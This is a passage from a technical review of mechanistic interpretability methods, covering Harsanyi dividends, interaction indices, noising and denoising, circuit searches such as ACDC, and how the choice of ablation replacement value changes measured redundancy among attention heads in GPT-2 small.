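- The average score doesn't fall too steeply as parts are hidden. With *m*′ parts visible, it must be at least (*m*′/*m*)ᵖ of the score with *m* parts visible, for some constant *p*.

The limit grows roughly as *n* to the power *p*, rather than as 2ⁿ, though it is looser when positive and negative dividends nearly cancel. Ren and colleagues tested three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, on 1,000 sentences, hiding different combinations of ten words in each. They found that *p* was about 0.9 to 1.5. Between 85% and 90% of the sentences met the second condition, depending on the model. In these sentences, an average of 29 to 51 of the 1,024 possible dividends were larger than 5% of the largest one. In the other sentences, the average was still only 43 to 80. The proven limit was much higher, averaging about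 180 to 290.

These results come from masking inputs, and none of the studies ablates heads or neurons. Li and Zhang mask words, the legal study masks phrases, and Ren and colleagues mask words, image regions and other inputs. The conditions look less plausible for components. With *p* at 1.5, a network with half its components intact would have to keep at least 35% of its score on average, but Ghorbani and Zou's image classifier collapsed well before all its filters were removed. Redundancy also breaks the first condition. Ren and colleagues note that the dividends aren't sparse when the inputs include a large OR, such as many blue patches that can each identify the sky. If the eleven name movers and backups were perfect substitutes, they would have 2,047 non-zero dividends. Ren and colleagues suggest separating out such OR effects first, but their proof doesn't show that the remainder will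 be sparse.

Noise is another obstacle. A dividend for a set of *s* members combines 2ˢ measurements of *v*, so if each has independent noise, the variance of the dividend is 2ˢ times that of a single measurement. For ten heads, the typical error would be 32 times that of a single measurement.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) calculates Harsanyi dividends for pairs and triples of attention heads, but without ablating anything. Its value function is the joint entropy of the heads, a measure of how varied their behaviour is, based on which token each head attends to most in 500 maths examples. This measures whether heads behave alike, but not whether one can replace another. Two heads could attend to the same tokens and write unrelated information, and a backup could attend differently from the head it replaces. The paper also gives the dividend of a pair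 as the mutual information between the heads, although its general formula gives *minus* the mutual information.

### Why ablation reverses the sign

Gong and colleagues apply the Möbius transform to ablations directly. Instead of starting with an empty network and restoring components, they start with the intact network and measure the damage from removing a set *M*:

*D*(*M*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *M*)

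In the three-head network, ablating A or B alone causes 0 damage, and ablating both causes 2. The pair's dividend is therefore 2 − 0 − 0 = +2 for the damage, whereas it was −2 for *v*. The signs differ because an OR among intact components is an AND among ablations. The signal survives if A *or* B is intact, so it disappears only if A *and* B are ablated.

This holds for larger sets too. Putting *D* into Harsanyi's formula gives exactly Li and Zhang's formula for OR terms, so one can also read their OR terms as the damage that appears only when every member of a set is missing.

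The reversal makes it easy to misread a negative interaction. For the name movers and backups as two groups, the interaction is −0.72 if we count intact groups and +0.72 if we count ablated ones, and both values indicate redundancy. For a set that includes all the players, the sign reverses if the number of players is even and stays the same if it is odd. Three interchangeable heads, for example, have a three-way dividend of +2 both in *v* and in the damage from ablating them. For smaller sets, the magnitude may also differ, because the dividend of *v* comes from runs in which all other players are ablated, and the dividend of the damage comes from runs in which they are intact.

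Gong and colleagues use this to show exactly what we measure when we remove the main heads and then test a possible backup. The damage from ablating the backup at that point, minus the damage from ablating it in the intact network, equals the sum of all damage dividends that include the backup and at least one of the removed heads. This sum is exact and includes interactions of every size. But it doesn't show which of the removed heads the backup can replace, and positive and negative dividends may cancel.

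### Noising and denoising

Calculating all the terms takes 2ⁿ runs, so researchers who study how components connect usually look for simpler signs of AND and OR. They compare two prompts, an original and an altered one that calls for a different answer. *Noising* means running the network on the original prompt while replacing a component's output with its output from the altered prompt. *Denoising* means running the network on the altered prompt while replacing a component's output with its output from the original. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

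Noising and denoising give different results for AND and OR. Suppose C depends on A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it, because the other is still wrong. If C needs only one of them, noising either has no effect, while denoising either restores the behaviour. When the effects of A and B add up, both tests detect them.

| What C computes | Effect of noising A alone | Effect of denoising A alone |
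|---|---|---|
| A and B, worth 1 | Lose 1 | None |
| A or B, worth 1 | None | Gain 1 |
| A plus B, worth 1 each | Lose 1 | Gain 1 |

Noising one component compares the intact network with the network that lacks it, so it is a form of single ablation. Denoising is close to the opposite end of the Shapley average, where a component joins an empty coalition, but it differs for a late component because the inserted output already reflects everything the earlier components did on the original prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imagined circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, even though the neuron normally depends on the head. In the coalition that contains only the neuron, the head would be ablated, so the neuron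 would not receive the combination it responds to.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. On the IOI task, noising can rank the backups above the heads they replace. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found a noising effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups. When they repeated the measurement with some later components frozen, and averaged over different choices of which ones to freeze, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

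### Automated searches miss OR inputs

Automated searches for circuits mostly use noising. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such search, ACDC, which tests the connections between components one at a time, from the output back to the input. At each connection, it replaces the signal that the earlier component sends to the later one with the signal from the altered prompt. If this shifts the network's output probabilities by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently and continues with the reduced network.

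Because ACDC removes components permanently, it keeps only one input of an OR gate. Removing the first of two alternative inputs changes nothing, so ACDC discards it, which makes the other input essential, and ACDC keeps that one. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer built to compute an OR of two heads, using zero as the replacement value. ACDC found one of the two heads, as did a method that learns which components to keep. A third method, which ranks components by gradients, found neither. The order of the search determines which input ACDC keeps, and the resulting circuit can reproduce the behaviour even though it leaves out a backup.

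Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose running each search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They classify a connection as AND if only the noising search finds it, OR if only the denoising search finds it, and ADDER if both do. They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks: IOI, completing a date with a later year, and choosing a pronoun such as "themselves" that agrees with its subject. They ran the searches with ACDC, EAP (a gradient-based method) and EdgePruning (which learns a mask over connections), and compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections.

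Removing a circuit found with both tests harmed the model more than removing one of the same size found with noising alone, as expected if the noising circuits left out backups. The gap was largest for EAP, which estimates each connection's effect with all the others in place and so misses both inputs to an OR gate.

Chen and colleagues also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections that differed between pairs of circuits. The table shows how many more differences there were among noising-only circuits than among circuits from the combined method on the IOI task.

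| Connections in the circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

The pattern fits the OR explanation. ACDC and EdgePruning keep one of several alternatives somewhat arbitrarily, while EAP keeps none and so has less to vary. With ACDC and EdgePruning, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the noising circuits did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the combined circuits' practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

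The gates look plausible. In the circuit that ACDC found for the IOI task, OR inputs almost always came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND inputs usually came from heads with different functions, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that an induction head needed together. Chen and colleagues also tested the gates by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one did little damage for OR gates, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

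But the classification depends on a debatable choice by Chen and colleagues, who make the noising and denoising circuits about the same size because otherwise ADDER connections end up in the wrong class. If the sizes are exactly equal, the numbers of AND and OR connections must be equal too, whatever the network does, because the two circuits share all their ADDER connections. This may partly explain the nearly equal counts they report for ACDC. The other two search methods found far fewer OR connections, so the counts also depend on the method.

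Noising and denoising searches can also miss partial redundancy. If either of two heads alone adds 2 logits and both together add 3, noising one while the other is intact removes 1 logit, and denoising one while the other is noised adds 2. With a low enough threshold, both searches find both heads, so the heads are classified as ADDER even though a third of their joint effect is redundant.

The classification may also miss self-repair. Chen and colleagues' results show the three name movers as ADDER inputs to the final output, even though backups compensate when the name movers are ablated. This is probably because the search changes one connection at a time. Replacing what a name mover sends to the output doesn't change what it sends to the backups, so the backups don't compensate.

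Two later studies use these gates. *CLUE* (2025) uses them to choose which parts of a model to change when making it forget something. It simplifies ADDER gates to OR in the circuit to be forgotten and to AND in the circuit to be kept. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the gates to Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B and tracks the circuits during further training. The circuits moved considerably, especially in the attention heads, so a map of a model's backups may go out of date when the model is retrained.

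Vaidyanathan and colleagues criticise Chen, Yang and colleagues' approach for fixing the possible kinds of interaction in advance. This matters when a component needs any two of three inputs. Noising one input has no effect because two remain, and denoising one has no effect because one isn't enough, so neither single-input test detects any of the three. Harsanyi dividends describe this case, with +1 for each pair and −2 for all three, and each input has a Shapley value of 1/3. Computing these values requires runs in which two or more inputs are missing together.

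## Choosing a score for how components interact

A full list of dividends has an entry for every set of components, which is too many to calculate or read for most networks. An *interaction index* instead gives one number for each pair or small set, usually averaged over different states of the rest of the network. Different indices can give the same interaction different sizes and even different signs.

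### The second difference

Take two components *i* and *j*, and a coalition *T* that contains neither of them, called the *context*. Their *second difference* in that context is

Δᵢⱼ(*T*) = *v*(*T* with *i* and *j*) − *v*(*T* with *i*) − *v*(*T* with *j*) + *v*(*T*)

This equals what *i* adds when *j* is intact, minus what *i* adds when *j* is ablated. In the three-head network, A adds 2 logits without B and nothing with B, so their second difference is −2. It doesn't matter whether C is intact:

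- Empty context: 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2
- Context {C}: 3 − 3 − 3 + 1 = −2

For A and C, the second difference is 0 in both contexts. When *v* measures performance, a negative value means redundancy and a positive value means synergy. If *v* measures damage instead, the sign for a pair is reversed. For three components, the corresponding quantity is the change in the second difference of two of them when the third is restored.

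In most networks the second difference varies with the context. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, argue that one should compare what two players earn together with what they earn separately, and also look at what happens when they join other coalitions. The indices differ mainly in how they weight the contexts.

An interaction index can use just one context. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, call the second difference in the empty context the "internal" index, which is the pair's Harsanyi dividend. The "external" index is the second difference with all other components intact. For GPT-2 small's name movers and backups, treated as two groups, the external index is the −0.72 logits calculated earlier. Its advantage is that it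 never requires ablating more than the two players. But if three heads can replace one another, the external index is 0 for every pair, because the third head still supplies the signal. Finding that redundancy requires contexts in which other components are missing too.

### Four ways to average

The *Shapley interaction index* is the average second difference of *i* and *j* when the two are merged into one player and all players are put in random order. The context is the set of players that come before the merged player, and every context size is equally likely. Owen defined this index for pairs, and Grabisch and Roubens gave axioms for the version that covers larger sets.

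Under one of these axioms, the *recursive axiom*, the index for a pair equals *i*'s Shapley value when *j* is always intact minus *i*'s Shapley value when *j* is always ablated. In the three-head network, A's Shapley value is 0 if B is always intact and 2 if B is always ablated, so the index is again −2. The index is therefore a good choice for measuring how much one head's importance depends on another. Fujimoto and colleagues consider the general form of the axiom "tailor-made" and show that more natural conditions lead to the same index.

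The *Banzhaf interaction index* is the unweighted average of the second difference over all 2ⁿ⁻² contexts. It suits experiments that ablate each component with probability one half, and cases where only the ranking of pairs matters. It has the same recursive property, with Banzhaf values in place of Shapley values.

Neither of these indices divides up the network's total performance. The Shapley values of the single components already sum to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), so adding scores for pairs usually makes the sum wrong. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, give the example of *n* components whose performance is 1 when all are present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/(*n* − 1), so the pair scores alone sum to *n*/2, which is ten times the total performance when there are 20 components.

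The *Shapley-Taylor* index restores efficiency. The researcher first chooses a *maximum order*, the size of the largest sets to score. Every smaller set gets its Harsanyi dividend, and sets of the maximum size get an average of differences. For pairs, this is the average second difference over random orderings of the components, taken in the context of the components that come before both *i* and *j*. On average, only a third of the other components are intact in that context, compared with half for the other three indices. Shapley-Taylor makes sense when the scores should add up to the total and a nearly empty network still works well enough for its output to be meaningful.

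Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treat the problem as one of prediction. They look for scores that best reproduce *v*:

*v*(*S*) ≈ the sum of the scores of all subsets of *S*, up to the maximum order

Faith-Shap computes scores by a weighted least-squares fit to *v* that must be exact for the empty and full networks. Every other coalition of size *s* has a weight proportional to 1/[C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*)], where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of coalitions of that size. If the maximum order is one, the scores are the ordinary Shapley values. If it is two, each pair's score is an average of second differences that favours medium-sized contexts. Faith-Shap is the natural choice for predicting *v* on coalitions that nobody has run.

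All four indices satisfy linearity and symmetry, and assign zero to any interaction involving a component that adds the same amount to every coalition. The table lists their differences, where *t* is the number of components in the context. The weights for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are for a maximum order of two.

| Index | Total weight on contexts of size *t*, for a pair | Scores sum to the total? | What singles it out |
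|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/(*n* − 1) | No | Recursive axiom, starting from Shapley values |
| Banzhaf interaction | C(*n* − 2, *t*)/2ⁿ⁻² | No | Recursive axiom, starting from Banzhaf values |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2(*n* − 1 − *t*)/[*n*(*n* − 1)] | Yes | Effects too large for the maximum order go only to the largest scored sets |
| Faith-Shap | 6(*t* + 1)(*n* − 1 − *t*)/[(*n* + 1)*n*(*n* − 1)] | Yes | Best weighted fit to *v* |

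### Many copies and broken networks

The weights matter when more than two heads can do the same job. If *k* heads can each supply a 2-logit signal, the second difference for two of them is −2 when all the other copies are missing, and 0 otherwise. The formulas above then give these scores for each pair of copies:

| Copies | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
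|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.6 |
| 8 | −0.29 | −0.03 | −0.5 | −0.17 |

Each pair's score weakens as the number of copies grows, just as the values of single components do. The Shapley-Taylor score weakens least because it puts the most weight on small contexts, where the other copies are likely to be missing.

Small contexts can also distort interaction scores. Tsai and colleagues describe a job for 11 people that needs at least two of them. Once two people take part, each participant adds 1 to the payoff, but each pair subtracts 0.1 because they cooperate poorly. A sensible interaction score for a pair would be about −0.1. With a maximum order of two, Faith-Shap gives −0.091 and the Banzhaf interaction index gives −0.113, but the Shapley interaction index gives 0 and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1.

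The requirement for two people causes this. If nobody else is working, two people together earn 1.9 and either alone earns nothing, so their second difference is +1.9. With one other person working, it is −1.1, and with two or more, it is −0.1. Shapley-Taylor puts 18% of its weight on the empty context, which is enough to make a mild redundancy look like synergy. A network that stops working when most of its components are missing, as Ghorbani and Zou's image classifier did, could produce the same error.

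No index is therefore best for finding redundancy in every network, but for a small group of heads there is no need to choose just one. The eleven name movers and backups have 2,048 coalitions, and once *v* is known for all of them, all four indices can be calculated without running the model again. If the indices disagree about a pair, the pair's interaction depends on which other heads are in the coalition, and the second differences show where it changes.

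### An effect that needs three components

Suppose a network's performance is 1/2 when components A, B and C are all intact, and 0 otherwise. The second difference for A and B is 0 without C and 1/2 with C. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices weight these two cases equally, so each pair scores 1/4. Shapley-Taylor, at a maximum order of two, gives the case without C a weight of 2/3 and the case with C a weight of 1/3, so each pair scores 1/6.

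| Index | Each component | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order two | 0 | 1/6 | not scored |
| Faith-Shap, maximum order two | −1/12 | 1/4 | not scored |
| Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap, maximum order three | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

This game also shows why Shapley's axioms, which determine a unique score for single components, don't determine one for pairs. At a maximum order of two, symmetry requires the three components to have the same score *s* and the three pairs to have the same score *p*. Efficiency then requires 3*s* + 3*p* = 1/2. Any *s* and *p* that sum to 1/6 meet these requirements, so each index needs a further rule. Shapley-Taylor sets *s* to 0. Faith-Shap uses a negative *s* because it gives a better fit. Its scores predict −1/12 for one intact component and +1/12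 for two, while the true value is 0 in both cases. Shapley-Taylor correctly predicts 0 for one intact component but predicts 1/6 for every pair, and its total squared error is twice as large.

Faith-Shap's value of −1/12 is a correction that makes sense only together with the pair scores, so it does not mean that a component does harm.

At a maximum order of three, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both give the whole 1/2 to the set of three and nothing to the pairs, so their pair scores mean little without the maximum order. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) notes the same dependence for *n-Shapley values*, a variant of the Shapley interaction index. The original Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices have no maximum order, so their pair scores don't change when one also scores larger sets.

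Raising the maximum order greatly increases the number of interactions to score. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) could not compare its method with ones that list every interaction, because its inputs had up to 512 parts.

### What one signed number can hide

The previous section ended with a component that needs any two of three inputs. If the output is worth 1, the second difference for two of the inputs is +1 when the third is missing, because both are then necessary, and −1 when the third is present, because either one is then enough. The Shapley interaction index, the Banzhaf interaction index and Faith-Shap at a maximum order of two all average these to 0, the same score as two inputs that never interact. Shapley-Taylor gives +1/3, which reflects the synergy but not the redundancy. Dhamdhere and colleagues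 find the zeros "unexpected" and prefer the +1/3, but neither score shows that the interaction changes sign depending on the third input.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that a signed score for each pair is the wrong kind of output. They want to separate three kinds of contribution: *unique* (present whatever else is intact), *redundant* (available from other components too) and *synergistic* (present only alongside others). Their theorem concerns a model whose output is 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. They replace missing inputs with random bits, so the expected output is 1/2 if any input is missing, and 0 or 1 if all three are present. This is the same as the three-component game, except that the joint effect is +1/2 for some inputs and −1/2 for others.

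By the theorem, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of 0, while the Shapley interaction index gives every pair +1/4 or −1/4. Neither result shows that the contribution is purely synergistic, because the zeros leave the effect out of the pair scores and the nonzero values make it look like an effect of pairs.

Whether the pairs score 0 depends on the maximum order. The proof assumes an order of at least three, but the theorem omits this condition for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap. At a maximum order of two, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair a score of magnitude 1/6 and Faith-Shap gives 1/4, with signs that change in the same way. At order three, the pairs correctly score 0 because no two inputs have any effect without the third. The effect appears instead in the score for the set of all three, which has magnitude 1/2.

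Aghilar and colleagues also limit the theorem's scope, calling it an exact failure in this one model, "not a universal impossibility statement". They expect the problem more generally where effects need three or more inputs and single inputs and pairs have none. They are less careful in their abstract, where they write that signed pair scores "fundamentally conflate" the three kinds of contribution. The two-out-of-three example supports a simpler general point, that a zero average over several contexts doesn't show whether nothing interacts or opposite interactions cancel.

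Their experiments with small networks trained on this task provide less evidence than they seem to. They report that their own scores are about 411 times as large as the Shapley interaction index, but the theorem's values of 1/2 and 1/4 imply a ratio of about 2. One possible reason is that they calculate the index from the network's output and their own scores from the prediction error. The joint effect on the output changes sign between inputs and may cancel in an average, while the joint effect on the error always has the same sign. The ratio for Faith-Shap is nearly identical, even though the theorem distinguishes between the two indices.

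### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

The alternative that Aghilar and colleagues propose gives each component three numbers. They work with the reduction in error when a component is restored, which is its marginal contribution if *v* is minus the error. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the component's marginal contribution in every context.
2. Take the minimum. This is the unique part, *U*.
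3. Take the *standalone gain*, which is the contribution to the empty coalition, and subtract the minimum. This is the redundant part, *R*.
4. Take the maximum and subtract the standalone gain. This is the synergistic part, *S*.

The three parts always sum to the maximum. *R* is what the component contributes alone but loses in its worst context, and *S* is what it contributes only when other components are present. The unique part is negative if the component does harm in some context.

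| Component | Minimum | Standalone gain | Maximum | *U* | *R* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in the three-head network | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C in the three-head network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A in the game that needs all three | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A in the game that needs any two of three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A in the three-head network, if nothing works without D | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

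The method works well in the first three cases, and it avoids dilution, because a head with twenty copies still has a redundant part of 2. But it misses redundancy in the last two. In the fourth row, the other two components can replace A, yet *R* is 0. In the fifth, D is the essential early component from the earlier example. A and B can still replace each other, but A has no effect alone, so the method counts its whole contribution as synergy. It misclassifies any redundancy that appears only when other components are working, which is a serious drawback for late heads that depend on earlier ones.

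Two related scores for pairs fix both cases. Aghilar and colleagues define a pair's synergy as its largest positive second difference in any context, and its redundancy as the size of its most negative one. In the two-out-of-three game, each pair has a synergy of 1 and a redundancy of 1. In the network with D, the pair A and B has a redundancy of 2 and a synergy of 0. Unlike the three numbers for a single component, these scores also identify which components can replace each other.

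In a test on artificial data, scores for redundancy matched the known answers poorly. Aghilar and colleagues trained networks on data with eight inputs, including one redundant pair, one synergistic pair, one synergistic set of three and one input with a unique effect. Across five training runs, the correlation with the known answers averaged 0.98 for unique parts and 0.91 for the synergy of pairs, but only 0.19 for the redundancy of single inputs and 0.26 for that of pairs. The known answers describe the data, though, and a network might use two redundant inputs in a way that makes neither replaceable. The low correlations may therefore reflect what the networks learned as well as a failure of the method.

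### Extremes and rare coalitions

These scores each depend on one or two contexts, as does the largest marginal contribution that Catav and colleagues use, so they are more sensitive to noise than averages. Aghilar and colleagues show that if every measurement of the error is within ε of its true value, *U* is within 2ε of its true value, and *R* and *S* are within 4ε of theirs. An average of second differences has a similar worst-case limit, but random errors mostly cancel in an average, whereas a search for the extreme tends to pick them out.

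With ten components, for example, each has 512 contexts. Suppose one component has no effect, and every run has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The component's Banzhaf value would typically be wrong by only about σ/16. But its largest measured contribution would average about 4.3σ and its smallest about −4.3σ, so it would appear to have sizeable redundant and synergistic parts. Running every coalition on the same prompts should reduce this problem, because much of the noise is then shared and cancels in the subtraction.

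Sampling only some of the contexts can cause the opposite error. If the sample misses the true minimum, the unique part comes out too high, and the redundant and synergistic parts come out too low. Aghilar and colleagues therefore warn that a positive *U* from a sample doesn't prove that the component contributes something unique.

Discarding the most extreme contexts would reduce the noise, but a backup's effect may appear only in rare contexts. If eight interchangeable heads all depend on D, each adds its 2 logits only when D is intact and the other seven are missing, which happens in one context in 256.

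## Choosing what replaces a removed component

The scores in the previous sections all come from *v*(*S*). To measure it, a researcher must replace the output of each removed component with something else. The choice of replacement can change a component's score, its rank, and whether it looks redundant.

### The same network with three replacement values

Suppose components A and B write the numbers *a* and *b*, and the network outputs min(1, *a* + *b*). On the prompt we test, *a* = *b* = 1, so either component alone is enough for the full output.

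| Replacement value | Output with neither | Output with one | Output with both | Single-ablation effect, each | Shapley value, each | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 |

With a replacement value of 0, this is the familiar case of two copies that share the credit equally.

If each removed component is replaced with 0.5, the two replacements add up to 1, so the output stays at 1 even when both components are missing. Every score is then zero, and the redundancy doesn't show up in the scores either.

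A replacement value of −1 offsets the remaining component's contribution. Ablating A leaves −1 + 1 = 0, so A now has a single-ablation effect of 1. Restoring the first component raises the output from −2 to 0, and restoring the second raises it from 0 to 1, so each component has a Shapley value of 1.5, the average of the two increases. The Shapley values sum to 3, which is the difference between the intact network's output of 1 and the output of −2 with both components ablated.

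For any replacement value *r* up to 0.5, A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.5 − *r*. A researcher could therefore give them any score of zero or more by changing only *r*. All of these scores satisfy Shapley's axioms, because the axioms determine the scores for a given game, and the replacement value is part of the game's definition. Aghilar and colleagues take the same view of their own scores and do not claim that any one choice is the correct one.

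The choice of replacement values also affects AND terms. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two inputs, *f* = *w*(*x* − 2)(*y* − 3), where *x* = 3 and *y* = 4. If 2 replaces *x* and 3 replaces *y*, removing either input brings the output to zero, so the whole output *w* is one AND term and each input has a Shapley value of 0.5*w*. If 1 replaces both, the dividends are −4*w* for *x*, −3*w* for *y* and 6*w* for the pair, and the Shapley values become −*w* for *x* and 0 for *y*. For products like this one, *m* badly chosen replacement values can turn a single term into as many as 2ᵐ.

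Ren, Zhou and colleagues therefore learn replacement values that remove existing terms without creating new ones. They also measured how much the usual choices leave behind or add in image classifiers, with lower scores being better. Neither zero nor the mean is a safe default, because zero scored worse on handwritten digits (1.17 against 0.30) and the mean scored worse on small colour photographs (0.80 against 0.66). But simplicity cannot be the only criterion, because the simplest description of min(1, *a* + *b*) comes from replacing both components with 0.5, which hides their effects.

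### Five replacements and the questions they answer

| Replacement | What overwrites the output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean | Its average output over a set of prompts | Does it matter that its output varies between prompts? |
| Resampled | Its output on another prompt drawn at random | What happens if it responds to the wrong prompt? |
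| Counterfactual prompt | Its output on a matching prompt with one feature altered | Does it carry information about that feature? |
| Optimal | The constant that harms the network least | How well can the network do without any information from it? |

A head's output on a prompt is the sum of its average output and a deviation specific to that prompt. Zero replacement removes both parts, while mean replacement removes only the deviation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains in a study of attention heads in reasoning models. The study uses zero replacement but treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the head is necessary under complete removal. If a head writes nearly the same vector on every prompt, later layers have adapted to that vector during training, and removing it can disrupt them even though it carries no information about the prompt.

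Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of replacement can change which parts belong to a circuit. They used tiny transformers compiled from programs, so the algorithm is known. One of them outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head uses one connection only to get the position of each character, and the positions are the same for every input. The head therefore gets the same positions from a resampled signal, and the connection does not seem to matter. Replacing the signal with zeros removes the positions and breaks the computation.

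Conmy and colleagues tested their circuit searches on these models, and the searches missed some connections. The searches used resampled signals as replacements, but Conmy and colleagues compared the results with the circuit required when the replacements are zeros. Miller and colleagues used the same type of replacement for the search and the reference circuit, and adjusted two of the three methods to test connections instead of whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

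The same distinction applies to the IOI task. Miller and colleagues suggest zero replacement for a circuit that includes the mechanism that predicts a name as the next word. Mean replacement leaves that mechanism mostly in place and tests how the model selects between the names.

A resampled output has the advantage that the component actually produces it on some prompt, which is rarely true of an average. But it also carries specific wrong information. Taking the output from a counterfactual prompt that differs as little as possible from the original limits this problem, and noising does this. Finding suitable pairs of prompts takes ingenuity for each new task and may be impossible for broad behaviours.

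Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over prompts that name three unrelated people, while Gong and colleagues replaced it with zeros. Ablating the same three name mover heads lowered the logit difference by 5% in the first study and 11% in the second. The studies also used different prompts, so the replacement value may explain only part of that gap.

### Losing information and inserting it

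Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that an ablation can do damage through *deletion*, which removes information the network needs, or through *spoofing*, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing can make the network treat one prompt like another, or give later layers a contradictory mixture of information that they did not receive in training. An importance score should measure deletion, so they look for the replacement that causes the least spoofing.

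*Optimal ablation* replaces the component's output with a single constant, the same for every prompt, chosen to bring the ablated network's predictions as close as possible to the intact network's. The search for this constant starts from the mean and uses gradient descent. The best constant cannot do worse than zero or the mean, which are also constants. It cannot do worse than resampling either, because the expected loss under resampling is an average of the losses from many constants, and at least one of those must be as good as the average. A counterfactual prompt can in principle do better, because its replacement still depends on the original prompt and may carry useful information about it.

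Li and Janson compared these methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, ablating one component at a time on the IOI task. The counterfactual prompts replaced the names with random ones.

| Replacement | Loss under optimal replacement as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Resampled | 18% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
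| Optimal | 100% | 0.91 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 89% | 1 |

Replacing a typical component here with a different constant does far less harm than replacing it with zero, its mean or a resampled value, even though that constant reveals no more about the prompt. By this reasoning, most of the damage from those three replacements is spoofing. The component rankings also differ, especially under zero replacement.

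Spoofing matters for redundancy because a backup can replace a missing signal more easily than it can cancel a false one. In the earlier example, min(1, *a* + *b*), suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 on half of the prompts and both 0 on the rest. The intact output is then 1 or 0, and we can set *v* to minus the mean squared difference from that output.

| Replacement | Error without A | Error without A and B | Shapley value, each | Second difference |
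|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Mean (0.5) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Resampled | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Optimal, refitted for each coalition | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.25 |

Resampling sometimes gives A an output of 1 on a prompt where it should be 0. B correctly outputs 0, but the network adds the two and outputs 1. This error makes A look important on its own, and the second difference is 0, as if A and B were unrelated. The Shapley value also equals the single-ablation effect, so the gap between them that usually suggests redundancy is missing. Zero replacement shows the redundancy most clearly here, but only because an output of 0 means "no signal" in this network.

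The last row shows a practical problem with optimal replacement, which is that the best constants depend on what else is missing. If only A is missing, the best constant is 0. If both are missing, the best constants are any two that sum to 0.5, such as 0.25 each, since the network then always outputs 0.5 and its error is 0.25. Using 0 for both would double that error. A Shapley calculation therefore has to either refit the constants for every coalition or fix one set for all of them, and these two options define different games. Li and Janson met this problem with ACDC, the search that removes connections one at a time, and considered it intractable to refit the constants for every circuit it tries.

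A head can score low under optimal replacement even when it contributes to the network's answers, because the constant that replaces it is learned in training and can supply a helpful default. If every prompt in a dataset had the same right answer, the constant could push towards that answer, and the head that normally provides it would score close to zero. The score measures only how much the network needs the head's information about the particular prompt.

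### How the altered prompt changes the ranking

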